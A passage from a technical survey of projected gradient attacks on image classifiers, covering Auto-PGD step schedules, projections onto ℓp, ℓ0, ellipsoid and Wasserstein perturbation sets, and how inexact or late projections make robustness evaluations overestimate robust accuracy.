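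PGD can also level off because of its step size. If the steps are too large, the attack jumps back and forth across a peak, and if they are too small, it settles on the nearest one. Auto-PGD, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced, adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with steps of 2ε, as wide as the whole ball, and reviews its progress at checkpoints that become more frequent. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint it halves the step size if either condition holds:

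- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- It did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each update also uses momentum by adding 75% of the new projected step to 25% of the previous move, then projecting the result again.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models. Most of the exceptions were defences that hide useful gradients, against which a fixed step of 2ε worked best. On average, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy to 54.00%, only slightly below the 54.84% reached by the strongest single fixed-step version. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to tune a step size for each model, which is a common source of error.

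Auto-PGD may still stop too early. AutoAttack gives it 100 iterations per run by default. Liang and colleagues allowed 500 on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on 85 larger photographs, and the highest loss often appeared only after iteration 100. Raising the loss on an image that already fools the network does not change robust accuracy, so this finding does not show how much robust accuracy would fall with more iterations.

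### Other convex sets with workable projections

Most values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞ have no projection formula, but the ball is still convex and the projection still exists. The same Lagrange argument as for ℓ1 shows that each magnitude v becomes the solution z of

z + λp·zᵖ⁻¹ = v.

For p = 1.5, this equation is quadratic in √z, so only λ requires a search. For p = 8, it contains z⁷, so a program must solve it numerically for every entry each time it tries a new λ. With δ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.4, the p = 1.5 projection is about (0.348, −0.113, 0.045). This projection shrinks the small entries by a larger proportion than the large one, as ℓ1 does, but no entry becomes zero.

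Standard attack packages leave out norms such as p = 1.5 and p = 8, which Liang and colleagues used to test a general-purpose solver. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, avoided projection by using a Frank–Wolfe method, which moves towards the point in the allowed set that is best for a linear approximation of the loss. Their attack keeps pixel values within their valid range, but it became numerically unstable for p below 1.01. Across nine networks and four image collections, p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. The study measured sparsity and smoothness with mathematical indices, so it does not show that people find such changes harder to see.

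Projection also extends to ellipsoids. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis et al., September 2026) limits a weighted length of the change δ, requiring δᵀMδ ≤ ε². The matrix M weights combinations of pixels according to wave patterns that are localised in the image. The steepest step is proportional to M⁻¹g, which gives more weight to directions in which the ellipsoid is long. A point δ outside the ellipsoid is projected to (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. Along an axis with weight μ, this divides the change by 1 + 2λμ, so heavily weighted directions shrink most. The weighted length falls steadily as λ grows, so exactly one λ brings it to ε. A bisection search finds this λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, which Kouni and colleagues report takes negligible time compared with applying the matrices.

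Attacks clip the final image to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping can only shrink the entries of the perturbation δ, so it never increases an ℓp norm. On an ellipsoid, however, it can increase the weighted squared length δᵀMδ if M links different pixels. Suppose that δᵀMδ = δ₁² + δ₂² − 1.8δ₁δ₂. For δ = (0.1, 0.1) this is 0.002, but if the first pixel is already at full brightness, clipping changes δ to (0, 0.1) and the value rises to 0.01. Clipping can therefore move a feasible perturbation outside the ellipsoid, so an evaluator should check the constraint again afterward.

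*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) combines an ℓ1 budget with a cap on each pixel value's change. The resulting set is convex, and the projection soft-thresholds the entries by λ, which is found by bisection, and then clips them to the cap. Suppose δ is again (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the budget is 0.4, the cap is 0.25, and the valid pixel range doesn't restrict the changes. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then applying the cap gives (0.25, −0.05, 0), which uses only 0.30 of the budget. The joint projection lowers λ from 0.15 to 0.075 and gives (0.25, −0.125, 0.025), so the budget freed by capping the first entry goes to the other two.

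Shirian and colleagues measured how much the method of enforcing the cap matters by attacking 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary network classified correctly, with a total budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255. The ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD fooled the network on 92.21% of the images when it enforced the cap at every step, but on 46.72% when it ignored the cap during the search and clipped the finished change. For FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, the figures were 91.94% and 3.83%. Clipping probably weakens FMN more because its changes only just cross the decision boundary, so almost any trimming restores the correct label. All the images counted as successes were feasible, but clipping at the end made the attacks much weaker. An evaluator who relied on it with FMN would have concluded that an undefended network resisted 96% of attacks.

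The same experiments show that exact projection onto a convex set does not prevent a search from getting stuck. A cap only removes images from the perturbation set, so it could never help a perfect attack. But against a vision transformer on ImageNet, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every adversarial image it found with the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped search missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images. On another ImageNet network, a cap of 64/255 raised the success rate by 4 percentage points with one run and by 2 with five, which suggests that too little searching was part of the problem. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein had suspected that the worst points of an ℓ1 ball lie on its edges and corners, where they are hard to reach. Their version of Auto-PGD therefore spends its first 60% of iterations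 in balls of radius 3ε and 2ε before it projects onto the real set.

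## What fails when the set is not convex

A set can have a fast projection without being convex, and a convex set can have a slow one. The ℓ2 ball is convex and cheap to project onto, which makes the two properties easy to confuse, but all four combinations occur:

| | Cheap projection | Costly projection |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | ℓ2 ball | Wasserstein ball |
| Not convex | ℓ0 ball, outside of a ball | LPIPS ball |

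A Wasserstein ball limits how much brightness an attack moves and how far, and each projection onto it requires solving an optimisation problem. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images. An LPIPS ball is generally not convex, and no formula gives the nearest point in the ball.

The failure of an attack that uses a fast projection onto a non-convex set is harder to notice than a slow projection onto a convex set, which is obvious from the running time. The attack finishes quickly and returns only feasible images, even if it has missed most of the adversarial examples.

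The ℓ0 ball contains every image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. If k = 1, an attack may change the first pixel or the second, but the average of those two images changes both, so the set is not convex. Projection is still simple. Undoing a change of size v adds v² to the squared distance, so the nearest point keeps the k largest changes and undoes the rest. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so sometimes only part c of a change fits. Keeping that part instead of undoing the whole change reduces the squared distance by v² − (v − c)², and the projection keeps the k pixels with the largest reductions. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.95 and the change is 0.6, only 0.05 fits, and the reduction is 0.0575. A change of −0.3 to a mid-grey pixel fits entirely and gives a reduction of 0.09, so the projection keeps it first even though it is the smaller change. Croce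 and Hein extended PGD to such sets in 2019, reasoning that it needed only a fast projection.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack whose perturbation set is the outside of a ball. The attack searches for images that are very different from the original but keep its label. If a step ends inside the ball, the projection moves the image straight out to the surface. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network gave the original label, with almost full confidence, to images at an ℓ2 distance of about 16, which is 32 times the usual budget. A separately trained network recognised 48.5% of them. Borji's update clips pixel values before the projection, which can move them out of range again, so an implementation needs a final check.

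### Several nearest points and sudden jumps

A point outside a non-convex set can have several nearest points in the set. With k = 1, the change (0.5, 0.5) is equally close to (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and a program picks one by an arbitrary rule, such as the order of the pixels. Borji's search starts at the centre of a ball, which is equally close to every point on the surface, so the first gradient step alone determines the direction of the push.

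Exact ties are rare, but near a tie, a tiny change in the input can greatly change the projection. With k = 1, the projection takes (0.50, 0.51) to (0, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.50) to (0.51, 0). The inputs are 0.014 apart and the outputs are 0.72 apart, whereas projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. A rounding error can therefore change which pixel the attack alters, and two runs of the same attack on different hardware may return different images. *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints* (Barber and Ha, 2017) gives the example of the L-shaped region in which at least one of two coordinates is zero or negative. The projection jumps between the arms of the L along the whole diagonal, so every neighbourhood of the corner contains jumps.

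### A gap in the set

Suppose an attack may choose any x in [−1, 0.2] or [0.8, 1.5]. The attack starts at x = 0, the loss is x, and the classifier is wrong whenever x is above 1. The worst case is x = 1.5.

With steps of 0.1, PGD moves to 0.1 and then to 0.2. The next step reaches 0.3, but the projection returns it to 0.2, so the search is stuck there and the evaluator concludes that the attack failed. With steps of 0.4, PGD first reaches 0.4, which projects to 0.2. The next step reaches 0.6, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, so the projection moves it across the gap to 0.8. Two more steps bring the search to 1.5, and the evaluator concludes that the classifier is not robust.

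The threshold is a step of 0.3, because from 0.2 the step has to pass the midpoint of the gap at 0.5. At exactly 0.3 the outcome depends on how the program breaks the tie. Neither the loss nor the projection is to blame, since the loss is linear and the projection is exact. On the full interval from −1 to 1.5, every step size would reach 1.5. (A search over a single rotation angle has the opposite problem, because the allowed angles form a convex interval but the loss can have many peaks.)

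Random restarts help because a start drawn uniformly from the set lands in the right-hand piece 37% of the time, and steps of 0.1 are enough from there. Auto-PGD would also cross the gap because its first steps are very wide. But restarts require a way to sample from every piece, which is hard if the evaluator doesn't know how many pieces there are. Wide steps work only if they end closer to the useful piece than to any other.

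### Stationary points that are not maxima

At 0.2, PGD at least stops at a local maximum, but on other sets it can stop at a point with better allowed points right beside it.

Let the set be everything on or outside the unit disc in the plane, and let the loss be the height of the point. If PGD starts directly below the disc, it rises to (0, −1). A further step of 0.1 lands inside the disc at (0, −0.9), and the projection returns it to (0, −1). PGD is stuck there for every step size below 1, even though (0, −1) is the lowest point of the circle and moving along the circle in either direction would increase the loss. At a small angle of θ radians from the bottom, the height has risen by only about θ²/2. PGD misses this increase because the gradient at (0, −1) points straight up and has no component along the circle.

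A small sideways nudge lets PGD escape. With a step size of 0.1, the angle from the vertical grows by about 11% per step at first, because the projection pushes the point outwards and therefore slightly further sideways. PGD takes about 50 steps to get past the widest part of the disc, where it can begin to rise freely, if the nudge is 0.01 radians. It takes about 140 steps if the nudge is one millionth of a radian, which is more than the 100 iterations that AutoAttack allows by default. Random starts therefore keep PGD from getting stuck permanently, but a start close to the vertical line can still use up every iteration before PGD gets past the disc.

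Barber and Ha describe a similar trap in which PGD searches the 2-by-2 matrices of rank at most one for the closest match to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1 + ε. If PGD starts at the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 and its step size is below 1/(1 + ε), it never moves, even though better matrices in the set lie arbitrarily close. A larger step size would let it leave that point, but can make the search unstable if the objective curves sharply in other directions.

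### Why sparse attacks miss so much

The ℓ0 ball creates a huge number of true local maxima. Suppose an attack may change up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. For any choice of 20 pixels, the worst values for them give a local maximum over the whole set if all 20 differ from the original, because no small move can exchange one pixel for another. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the pixels. PGD exchanges pixels only when its step at an unused pixel is larger than the smallest change it currently keeps. If that change is 0.3, shorter steps adjust the values of the chosen pixels but don't replace any of them.

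*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) measured the effect with a budget of 20 pixels by comparing PGD₀, the version of PGD with exact ℓ0 projection, with sparse-AutoAttack. Sparse-AutoAttack is an ensemble of two improved gradient attacks and Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | PGD₀ | Sparse-AutoAttack |
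|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One trained against ℓ∞ changes | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Trained against PGD₀ | 56.0% | 2.4% |
| Trained against PGD₀ with TRADES | 61.1% | 4.5% |

The last two rows are the least favourable to PGD₀ because those networks were trained against it. Under PGD₀, both seemed robust on more than half of the test images, but they were robust on fewer than 5%. The network in the ℓ∞ row was not trained against PGD₀, and it also shows a large gap between apparent and actual robustness.

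The improved gradient attack, Sparse-PGD, chooses which pixels to change separately from their new values. It gives every pixel a score, updates the scores with gradient steps, and changes the 20 highest-scoring pixels. If it has chosen the same pixels for three iterations without succeeding, it draws new random scores. AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes and momentum did not help with ℓ0 budgets, so Zhong and Liu left them out.

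Against a network trained to resist Sparse-PGD, the attack's two versions left robust accuracy at about 75%, while Sparse-RS lowered it to 36.2%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attributes much of this gap to how Sparse-PGD uses the gradient. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but a newly chosen pixel may change from black to white. On nine RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28. On two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, it was negative. Sparse-PGD takes every step, including those that make the attack worse.

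The same paper introduces an attack that uses gradients to propose pixel exchanges but keeps an exchange only if it shrinks the classifier's margin. Removing that check raised measured robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points across five CIFAR-10 test settings. On one of the ℓ∞-trained networks, it rose from 5.0% to 25.6%. Both versions used the same perturbation set and the same method of proposing exchanges, so non-convexity alone cannot explain the failures. Non-convexity does make them more likely, because it rules out small trial moves from one pixel to another.

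A simplified calculation in the paper shows why the check matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack may change 20 pixels and needs 10 helpful ones among them, and the gradient carries no information. A search that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that exchanges random pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

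With the check, a single attack came within one percentage point of the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, or beat it, in 17 of 18 main settings. On a network trained against Sparse-PGD with TRADES, robust accuracy was 61.3% under the ensemble but 58.0% under the single attack, so even the ensemble can overestimate robust accuracy.

### Approximate projections

When no exact projection is available, an attack must approximate it, and the result can land outside the set or farther inside it than necessary. One approach is to describe the set as the points where a function c is at most zero, replace c with its linear approximation, and move to where that approximation equals zero.

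A projection step that linearises the constraint c(x) ≤ 0 falls short of the boundary when c is convex and overshoots it when c is concave. For the unit ball, the constraint function is c(x) = ‖x‖² − 1. At distance 2 from the centre, c is 3 and its slope is 4, so the step moves the point inwards by 0.75 to distance 1.25, which is still outside the ball. For the outside of the ball, the constraint function is c(x) = 1 − ‖x‖². At distance 0.5, c is 0.75 and the slope has size 1, so the step moves the point outwards by 0.75, again to distance 1.25, which is feasible but 0.25 past the boundary. A function computed by a neural network is usually neither convex nor concave, so the step can err in either direction.

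Another shortcut is bisection on the line back to the original image, which repeatedly tests the midpoint between a feasible and an infeasible point. On a convex set this always finds the one place where the line leaves the set. In the example with the gap, a search that has reached 1.7 tests 0.85, finds it feasible, and eventually arrives at 1.5. A search that has reached 1.55 tests 0.775, which lies in the gap, so it discards everything above that point and ends at 0.2, in the wrong piece of the set. The second attack fails even though its search had come closer to the worst case.

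In *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, Chzhen and Donti (2026) tested several methods on a planar set made of two separate crescents. Their PGD baseline ended at a feasible point in only 76% to 81% of the problems, depending on the type of objective. Exact projection would have given 100%, so the shortfall must come from how the baseline computed its projections. The problems were small and did not involve images, but they show that PGD can return infeasible points when its projections are inexact.

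Chzhen and Donti instead propose a learned projection. An encoder network maps a point to a simple space, an exact projection puts it inside a ball there, and a decoder network maps it back. With one decoder, 84% to 97% of the answers were feasible. With two decoders, all were feasible, but the average shortfall from the best value on quadratic objectives rose from 0.85 to 1.31. One possible reason is that a continuous decoder turns a ball into a single connected region, so a decoder whose outputs are always feasible may be covering only one crescent. Chzhen and Donti do not claim to guarantee feasibility, so an evaluator would have to check every output.

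### What theory still guarantees

On a convex set, projecting a gradient step never turns it into a step downhill. A weaker form of this survives on any closed set if the projection is exact. The current point x is in the set, so its projection x⁺ is at least as close to x + t·g as x is. Squaring the two distances and rearranging gives

g·(x⁺ − x) ≥ ‖x⁺ − x‖²/(2t),

which is half the bound for convex sets. With small enough steps, the loss still rises until PGD reaches a stationary point. The argument needs only the comparison of distances, so it also provides a test for approximate projections. If the approximate projection is further from x + t·g than x is, the attack should reject it.

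In *Projected gradient descent accumulates at Bouligand stationary points*, Olikier and Waldspurger (2024) analyzed a version of PGD that shortens each step until the loss increases by at least a fixed fraction of what the gradient predicts. If the loss has a continuous gradient, every point that the search keeps approaching is Bouligand stationary, meaning that no direction tangent to the set increases the loss to first order. If the gradient also changes at a bounded rate near each point, these points are also proximally stationary, meaning that a short enough gradient step from any of them projects back to the same point. Under its respective assumption, each condition is the strongest one based on the gradient alone that holds at every local maximum.

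The guarantee of Bouligand stationarity rules out some bad outcomes on ℓ0 balls. Suppose an attack may change two pixels and has changed only one. Earlier theory guaranteed only Mordukhovich stationarity, which is weaker. The attack meets that condition if the gradient is zero at the changed pixel and at one other, even if changing a third would raise the loss. PGD cannot converge to such a point. Once the attack has changed both pixels, however, Bouligand stationarity requires only that the gradient be zero at those two, so a poor choice of pixels can still satisfy it. The bottom of the unit disc also satisfies both conditions, since the tangent directions there are level or downwards. Olikier and Waldspurger also note that even an approximate local optimum cannot always be found in polynomial time unless P = NP.

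Attacks often depart from the algorithm in these theorems by using fixed step sizes, gradient signs or momentum. *Fully Convergent Projection-based Methods with Momentum under Nonconvex Geometric Constraints* (Lapucci and Scuppa, 2026) shows that the choice of direction matters. Its example, restated as a maximisation problem, has the loss 3x₂ − x₂² − x₁²/2 and allows only one nonzero coordinate. At (1, 0) the gradient is (−1, 3), so the direction (1, 3) goes uphill. But for any step size t below 1/2, the projection removes the second coordinate and leaves (1 + t, 0), where the loss is lower. Shortening the step therefore doesn't help, and the search stalls at (1, 0), which is not stationary in any sense.

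Near (1, 0) the set is a straight line, and the same problem would occur on a line, which is convex, so non-convexity isn't really the cause here. Sign steps in an ℓ∞ ball avoid the problem because clipping treats each entry separately. To avoid it, Lapucci and Scuppa reduce the momentum as the step gets shorter, so that very short steps follow the gradient alone.

Guaranteeing that the global optimum is reached requires assumptions about how far the set is from convex. A set's reach is the largest r for which every point closer than r to the set has a single nearest point in it. Sets with positive reach are also called prox-regular. Convex sets have infinite reach. The outside of the unit disc has reach 1, and the set with the gap has reach 0.3, which is also the step size at which PGD could cross the gap. The ℓ0 ball has reach zero because, even arbitrarily close to the original image,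 changes can tie in size and give a point more than one nearest point in the ball.

Barber and Ha use a local concavity coefficient γ, defined at each point of the set. With Euclidean distance, γ = 1/(2r), where r is the local reach. Suppose the loss is smooth and strongly concave, curving downwards at a rate of at least α in every direction. If PGD starts close enough to the global maximum, and 2γ‖∇loss‖ stays below α by some margin in that neighbourhood, its distance to the maximum shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

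Suppose the allowed set is the unit circle and the loss is minus half the squared distance to a target at (0, h), with h between −1 and 1. This loss has α = 1, the circle has γ = 1/2, and the gradient at (0, −1) has length 1 + h, so the condition holds there exactly when h is negative. The target is then below the centre, and (0, −1) is the best allowed point. If h is positive, the best point is (0, 1), but PGD can get stuck at (0, −1). Barber and Ha also prove that the condition cannot be relaxed much in general, because at any point where γ is positive and finite, some strongly concave loss narrowly violates the condition and traps PGD there although better points exist.

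### What a neural-network constraint would have to satisfy

None of these global guarantees covers an ordinary attack, because a classifier's loss is not strongly concave. The assumptions about the set are a separate difficulty when a neural network defines it, as with LPIPS. Deng, Kalan and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection*, consider sets of the form c(x) ≤ 0 and require, among other things, that:

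- The gradient of c changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- The gradient of c has length at least σ > 0 everywhere on the boundary.
- From every infeasible point in the search region, some permitted direction reduces c at no less than a fixed positive rate.

The conditions on L and σ ensure that every point within σ/L of the set has a single nearest point. For the outside of the unit disc, c(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² has L = 2 and σ = 2, so σ/L = 1, which is the correct distance. The condition on infeasible points still fails because the gradient of c is zero at the centre of the disc, so a method that follows this gradient to restore feasibility would not move from there.

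Trained networks are not known to meet any of these conditions in a useful form. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The gradient can jump where a unit switches on, so there may be no finite L. Smooth units give a finite L over the range of valid images, but it may be so large that σ/L is smaller than one brightness step. Ordinary training does not keep the slope above a fixed σ on the boundary, or prevent c from having a local minimum at an infeasible point, where an attempt to return to the set would stall. Deng and colleagues caution that even meeting all three conditions would not provide an efficient way to compute the projection.

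## Wasserstein balls, which are convex but costly to project onto

The Wasserstein distance between two images, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness must move between pixels, and how far, to turn one image into the other. Moving an amount m over a distance d adds m·d to the total, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. For three pixels in a row with values (1, 0, 0), moving all the brightness one pixel to the right gives (0, 1, 0), at a Wasserstein distance of 1, and moving it two pixels gives (0, 0, 1), at a distance of 2. The ℓ2 distance from the original is 1.41 in both cases, because it depends only on how much each pixel changes, not on how far the brightness moves. The Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0, 0) contains (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.95, 0, 0.05) and every weighted average of the two.

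For larger images, a transport plan Π lists the amount Πᵢⱼ that moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance from x to z is the smallest possible value of

Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

over all non-negative plans in which row i sums to xᵢ and column j sums to zⱼ. The budget is usually relative to the image's total brightness, so ε = 0.1 lets an attack move 10% of the brightness by one pixel.

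Small shifts of an image produce small Wasserstein distances. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) shifted MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image width. The average Wasserstein distance grew roughly in proportion (1.0, 2.2 and 4.2), while the ℓ2 distance was already 5.2 for the smallest shift, more than the 3.21 between the 7 and the 9 in Goodfellow's example. Even so, shifting a whole image by one pixel moves all its brightness and gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, ten times a budget of 0.1.

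### The approximate projection of 2019

A Wasserstein ball is convex because averaging a transport plan from x to u with one from x to v gives a plan from x to the midpoint of u and v, and its transport cost is the average of the two. Projecting onto the ball is difficult because the plan is so large. A plan for a 784-pixel digit has 614,656 entries, and one for a 224-by-224 colour photograph has over 22 billion.

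Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, made the projection fast enough for PGD in two ways. They let each pixel send brightness only within the 5-by-5 square around it, which leaves 25 entries per pixel. They also changed the projection problem. If w is the image after a gradient step, their method looks for the image z and plan Π that minimise

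½‖w − z‖² + γ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

where Π turns x into z at a cost of at most ε. The second term is an entropy penalty with weight γ, which is smallest when the plan spreads brightness evenly. It forces the best plan into the form aᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ) · bⱼ, so the program needs only the row factors aᵢ, the column factors bⱼ and a single price ψ on distance. It repeats three updates:

1. Rescale the rows so that they sum to the original image x.
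2. Rescale the columns and update z together, so that the column sums equal z.
3. Adjust ψ to bring the cost of the plan towards the budget.

The first two updates in each round resemble the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard way to approximate Wasserstein distances by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix, so the method is called projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10, projecting 100 images took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each. PGD with this projection lowered the accuracy of an ordinary residual network from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack to 76%.

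Wong and colleagues argued that the approximation was safe. The entropy penalty changes which point the method returns but not the constraints, so every output lies in the true ball. Any adversarial example the attack finds is therefore valid, but the attack can still be weak, because a point in the ball can be a very poor projection.

### Unused budget

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured how inaccurate projected Sinkhorn is. They drew two random vectors with 400 entries, scaled each to sum to 1, and treated them as 20-by-20 images. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.797. They then projected one vector onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would have put it at distance 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn put it at 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 as they weakened the entropy penalty. Weakening the penalty further caused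 numerical failures. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should have stayed at 0.797, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to between 0.356 and 0.555.

The second test shows a more serious problem for PGD. When w is close to the original image, ‖w − z‖² can be almost zero, so the entropy penalty dominates and the plan spreads each pixel's brightness over its neighbours. The projection then pulls the image back towards the centre even if the image never left the ball. With small steps, each projection undoes the step before it, and Wu and colleagues found that the attack barely lowered accuracy.

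The spreading also seems to explain why the changes trace the shapes in the picture, which Wong and colleagues had taken for a property of Wasserstein attacks. Spreading brightness evenly has little effect in flat regions but a visible one at edges. The more exact attacks of Wu and colleagues moved only a few pixels, and the shapes reappeared when the researchers strengthened the entropy penalty.

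### Searching over plans

Wu and colleagues avoided the entropy penalty by running PGD on the transport plan Π instead of the image. The column sums of Π give the changed image, so the attack maximises the loss on that image over all plans that start from x and have a transport cost within the budget. The gradient of the loss with respect to Πᵢⱼ is its gradient with respect to pixel j of the changed image.

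After each gradient step, the new matrix G must be replaced by the nearest allowed plan. In an allowed plan, each row i is non-negative and sums to xᵢ, and the total transport cost stays within the budget. Only the cost condition links the rows. A multiplier λ replaces this condition with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost, and completing the square shows that the best plan for a given λ is the projection of G − λC onto the row conditions alone. Each row can then be projected onto a simplex separately, using the sorting method for ℓ1 balls. Raising λ never increases the plan's transport cost, so bisection finds the λ at which that cost equals the budget.

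In the three-pixel example, only the first pixel has any brightness to move, so only the first row matters. Its distances are (0, 1, 2), and the budget is 0.1. Suppose a gradient step takes the row from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.4, 0.6). Bisection between 0 and 1 starts at λ = 0.5, where the adjusted row (1, −0.1, −0.4) projects to (1, 0, 0). The transport cost is then 0, which is below the budget, so λ is too high. At λ = 0.25, the adjusted row (1, 0.15, 0.1) projects to (0.917, 0.067, 0.017), and the transport cost is 0.067 + 2 × 0.017 = 0.1, which equals the budget.

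Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which converged slowly. The bisection search they used instead usually stopped after 15 halvings on real images. The projection finds the nearest allowed transport plan to within a small numerical tolerance, but that plan may not produce the nearest image. The method's guarantees still hold because the allowed plans form a convex set and every image in the ball can be produced by one of them.

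### From 65.6% to 3.4%

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Wong and colleagues' residual network, which labels 94.76% of unaltered images correctly. All the attacks used 5-by-5 transport plans and straight-line distances between pixels.

| Attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/3,000 (the 2019 setting) | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/10,000 | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
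| Exact projection of plans | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Exact projection, pixel range ignored | 25.9% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A radius of 0.005 lets an attack move 0.5% of an image's brightness by one pixel. The often-quoted fall in accuracy from 65.6% to 3.4% compares a tuned version of the older attack, projected Sinkhorn, with the exact attack. At its original setting, projected Sinkhorn left accuracy at 85.7%. The comparison also favours projected Sinkhorn, because Wu and colleagues let it return pixel values above 1 but held the exact attack to the valid range. When both attacks follow the same rule, the exact attack reduces accuracy to 0.2%. A second attack, which used the Frank–Wolfe method instead of projection, reduced it to 3.7%. In 2019, projected Sinkhorn needed a radius twenty times as large to reduce this network's accuracy to 3%.

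The two attacks also took different steps, so poor projection is only part of the explanation. Projected Sinkhorn followed the signs of the gradient with a step size of 0.1, while the exact attack followed the gradient itself, scaled by its largest entry, with a step size of 0.01. To isolate the effect of the step, Hu and colleagues attacked an ordinary MNIST network using an entropy-based projection throughout. The attack needed an average radius of 0.460 to fool the network with the 2019 steps, but only 0.135 with larger steps along the gradient itself. The two causes interact, since a large step takes w far from the original, where the entropy penalty matters less. An evaluator who tuned only the step size would have found a much stronger attack without noticing that the projection was wrong.

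Adversarial training with projected Sinkhorn, the weak attack, also produced weak defences. At a radius of 0.1, the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained this way had 95.0% robust accuracy under projected Sinkhorn but only 1.1% under the exact attack. The ordinary network had 63.4% under the exact attack, so training had made the network far less robust at this radius. At 0.2, training raised robust accuracy from 91.2% to 92.4% under projected Sinkhorn but lowered it from 13.3% to 0.8% under the exact attack. The defence had some effect on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy at 0.005 was 42.2% for the defended network and 3.4% for the ordinary one. When Wu and colleagues trained with their own Frank–Wolfe attack, robust accuracy under the strongest of their attacks rose to 59.7% on MNIST at 0.5 and 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at 0.005.

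### Equal brightness and valid pixels

A transport plan moves brightness but cannot create or destroy it, so the distance is defined only between images with the same total brightness. Wong and colleagues therefore scaled every image to a total of 1 before measuring. Hu and colleagues pointed out that this puts a dimmed image at distance zero from the original. For example, dividing every pixel value by 30 made the defended MNIST network mislabel 86% of the test set. Hu and colleagues instead require the changed image to keep the original total. This rules out dimming, but it also rules out a slight brightening of the whole picture, which people would hardly notice.

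Clipping pixel values to their valid range can also push an image outside the ball. If an attack moves 0.2 onto a pixel at 0.9, clipping the result to 1 removes 0.1 of the brightness. The two images then have different totals, so no transport plan connects them. Rescaling them to equal totals makes the distance computable again, but that distance may exceed the budget. Hu and colleagues found that clipping put the images from their stronger attacks over budget by 50% on average, and sometimes by more than 200%. The 2019 attack also clipped, but it often used less than half its budget, so its images rarely left the ball. The claim that all its outputs were feasible held up largely because the attack was weak.

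Hu and colleagues built the pixel limit into their projection, whereas Wu and colleagues enforced it once, at the end of the attack, with a slower routine that caps how much brightness each pixel can receive. Like the late clipping that Shirian and colleagues tested on ℓ1 attacks, this can spoil a good perturbation found by the search. Against the defended MNIST network, the repaired Frank–Wolfe attack left 4.8% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and 39.6% at 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so this increase proves that the attack missed adversarial examples at 0.5.

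### Certificates and later work

In 2007, well before these attacks, Haibin Ling and Kazunori Okada published a more compact way to compute the Wasserstein distance. If distance is measured along rows and columns, any long move can be split into moves between neighbouring pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of absolute flows between neighbours that turn one image into the other. Moving 0.05 from the first of three pixels in a row to the third, for example, takes a flow of 0.05 across each of two borders. The Wasserstein ball becomes an ℓ1 ball of flows, with the extra condition that no pixel goes below zero. A 784-pixel digit has only 1,512 such flows.

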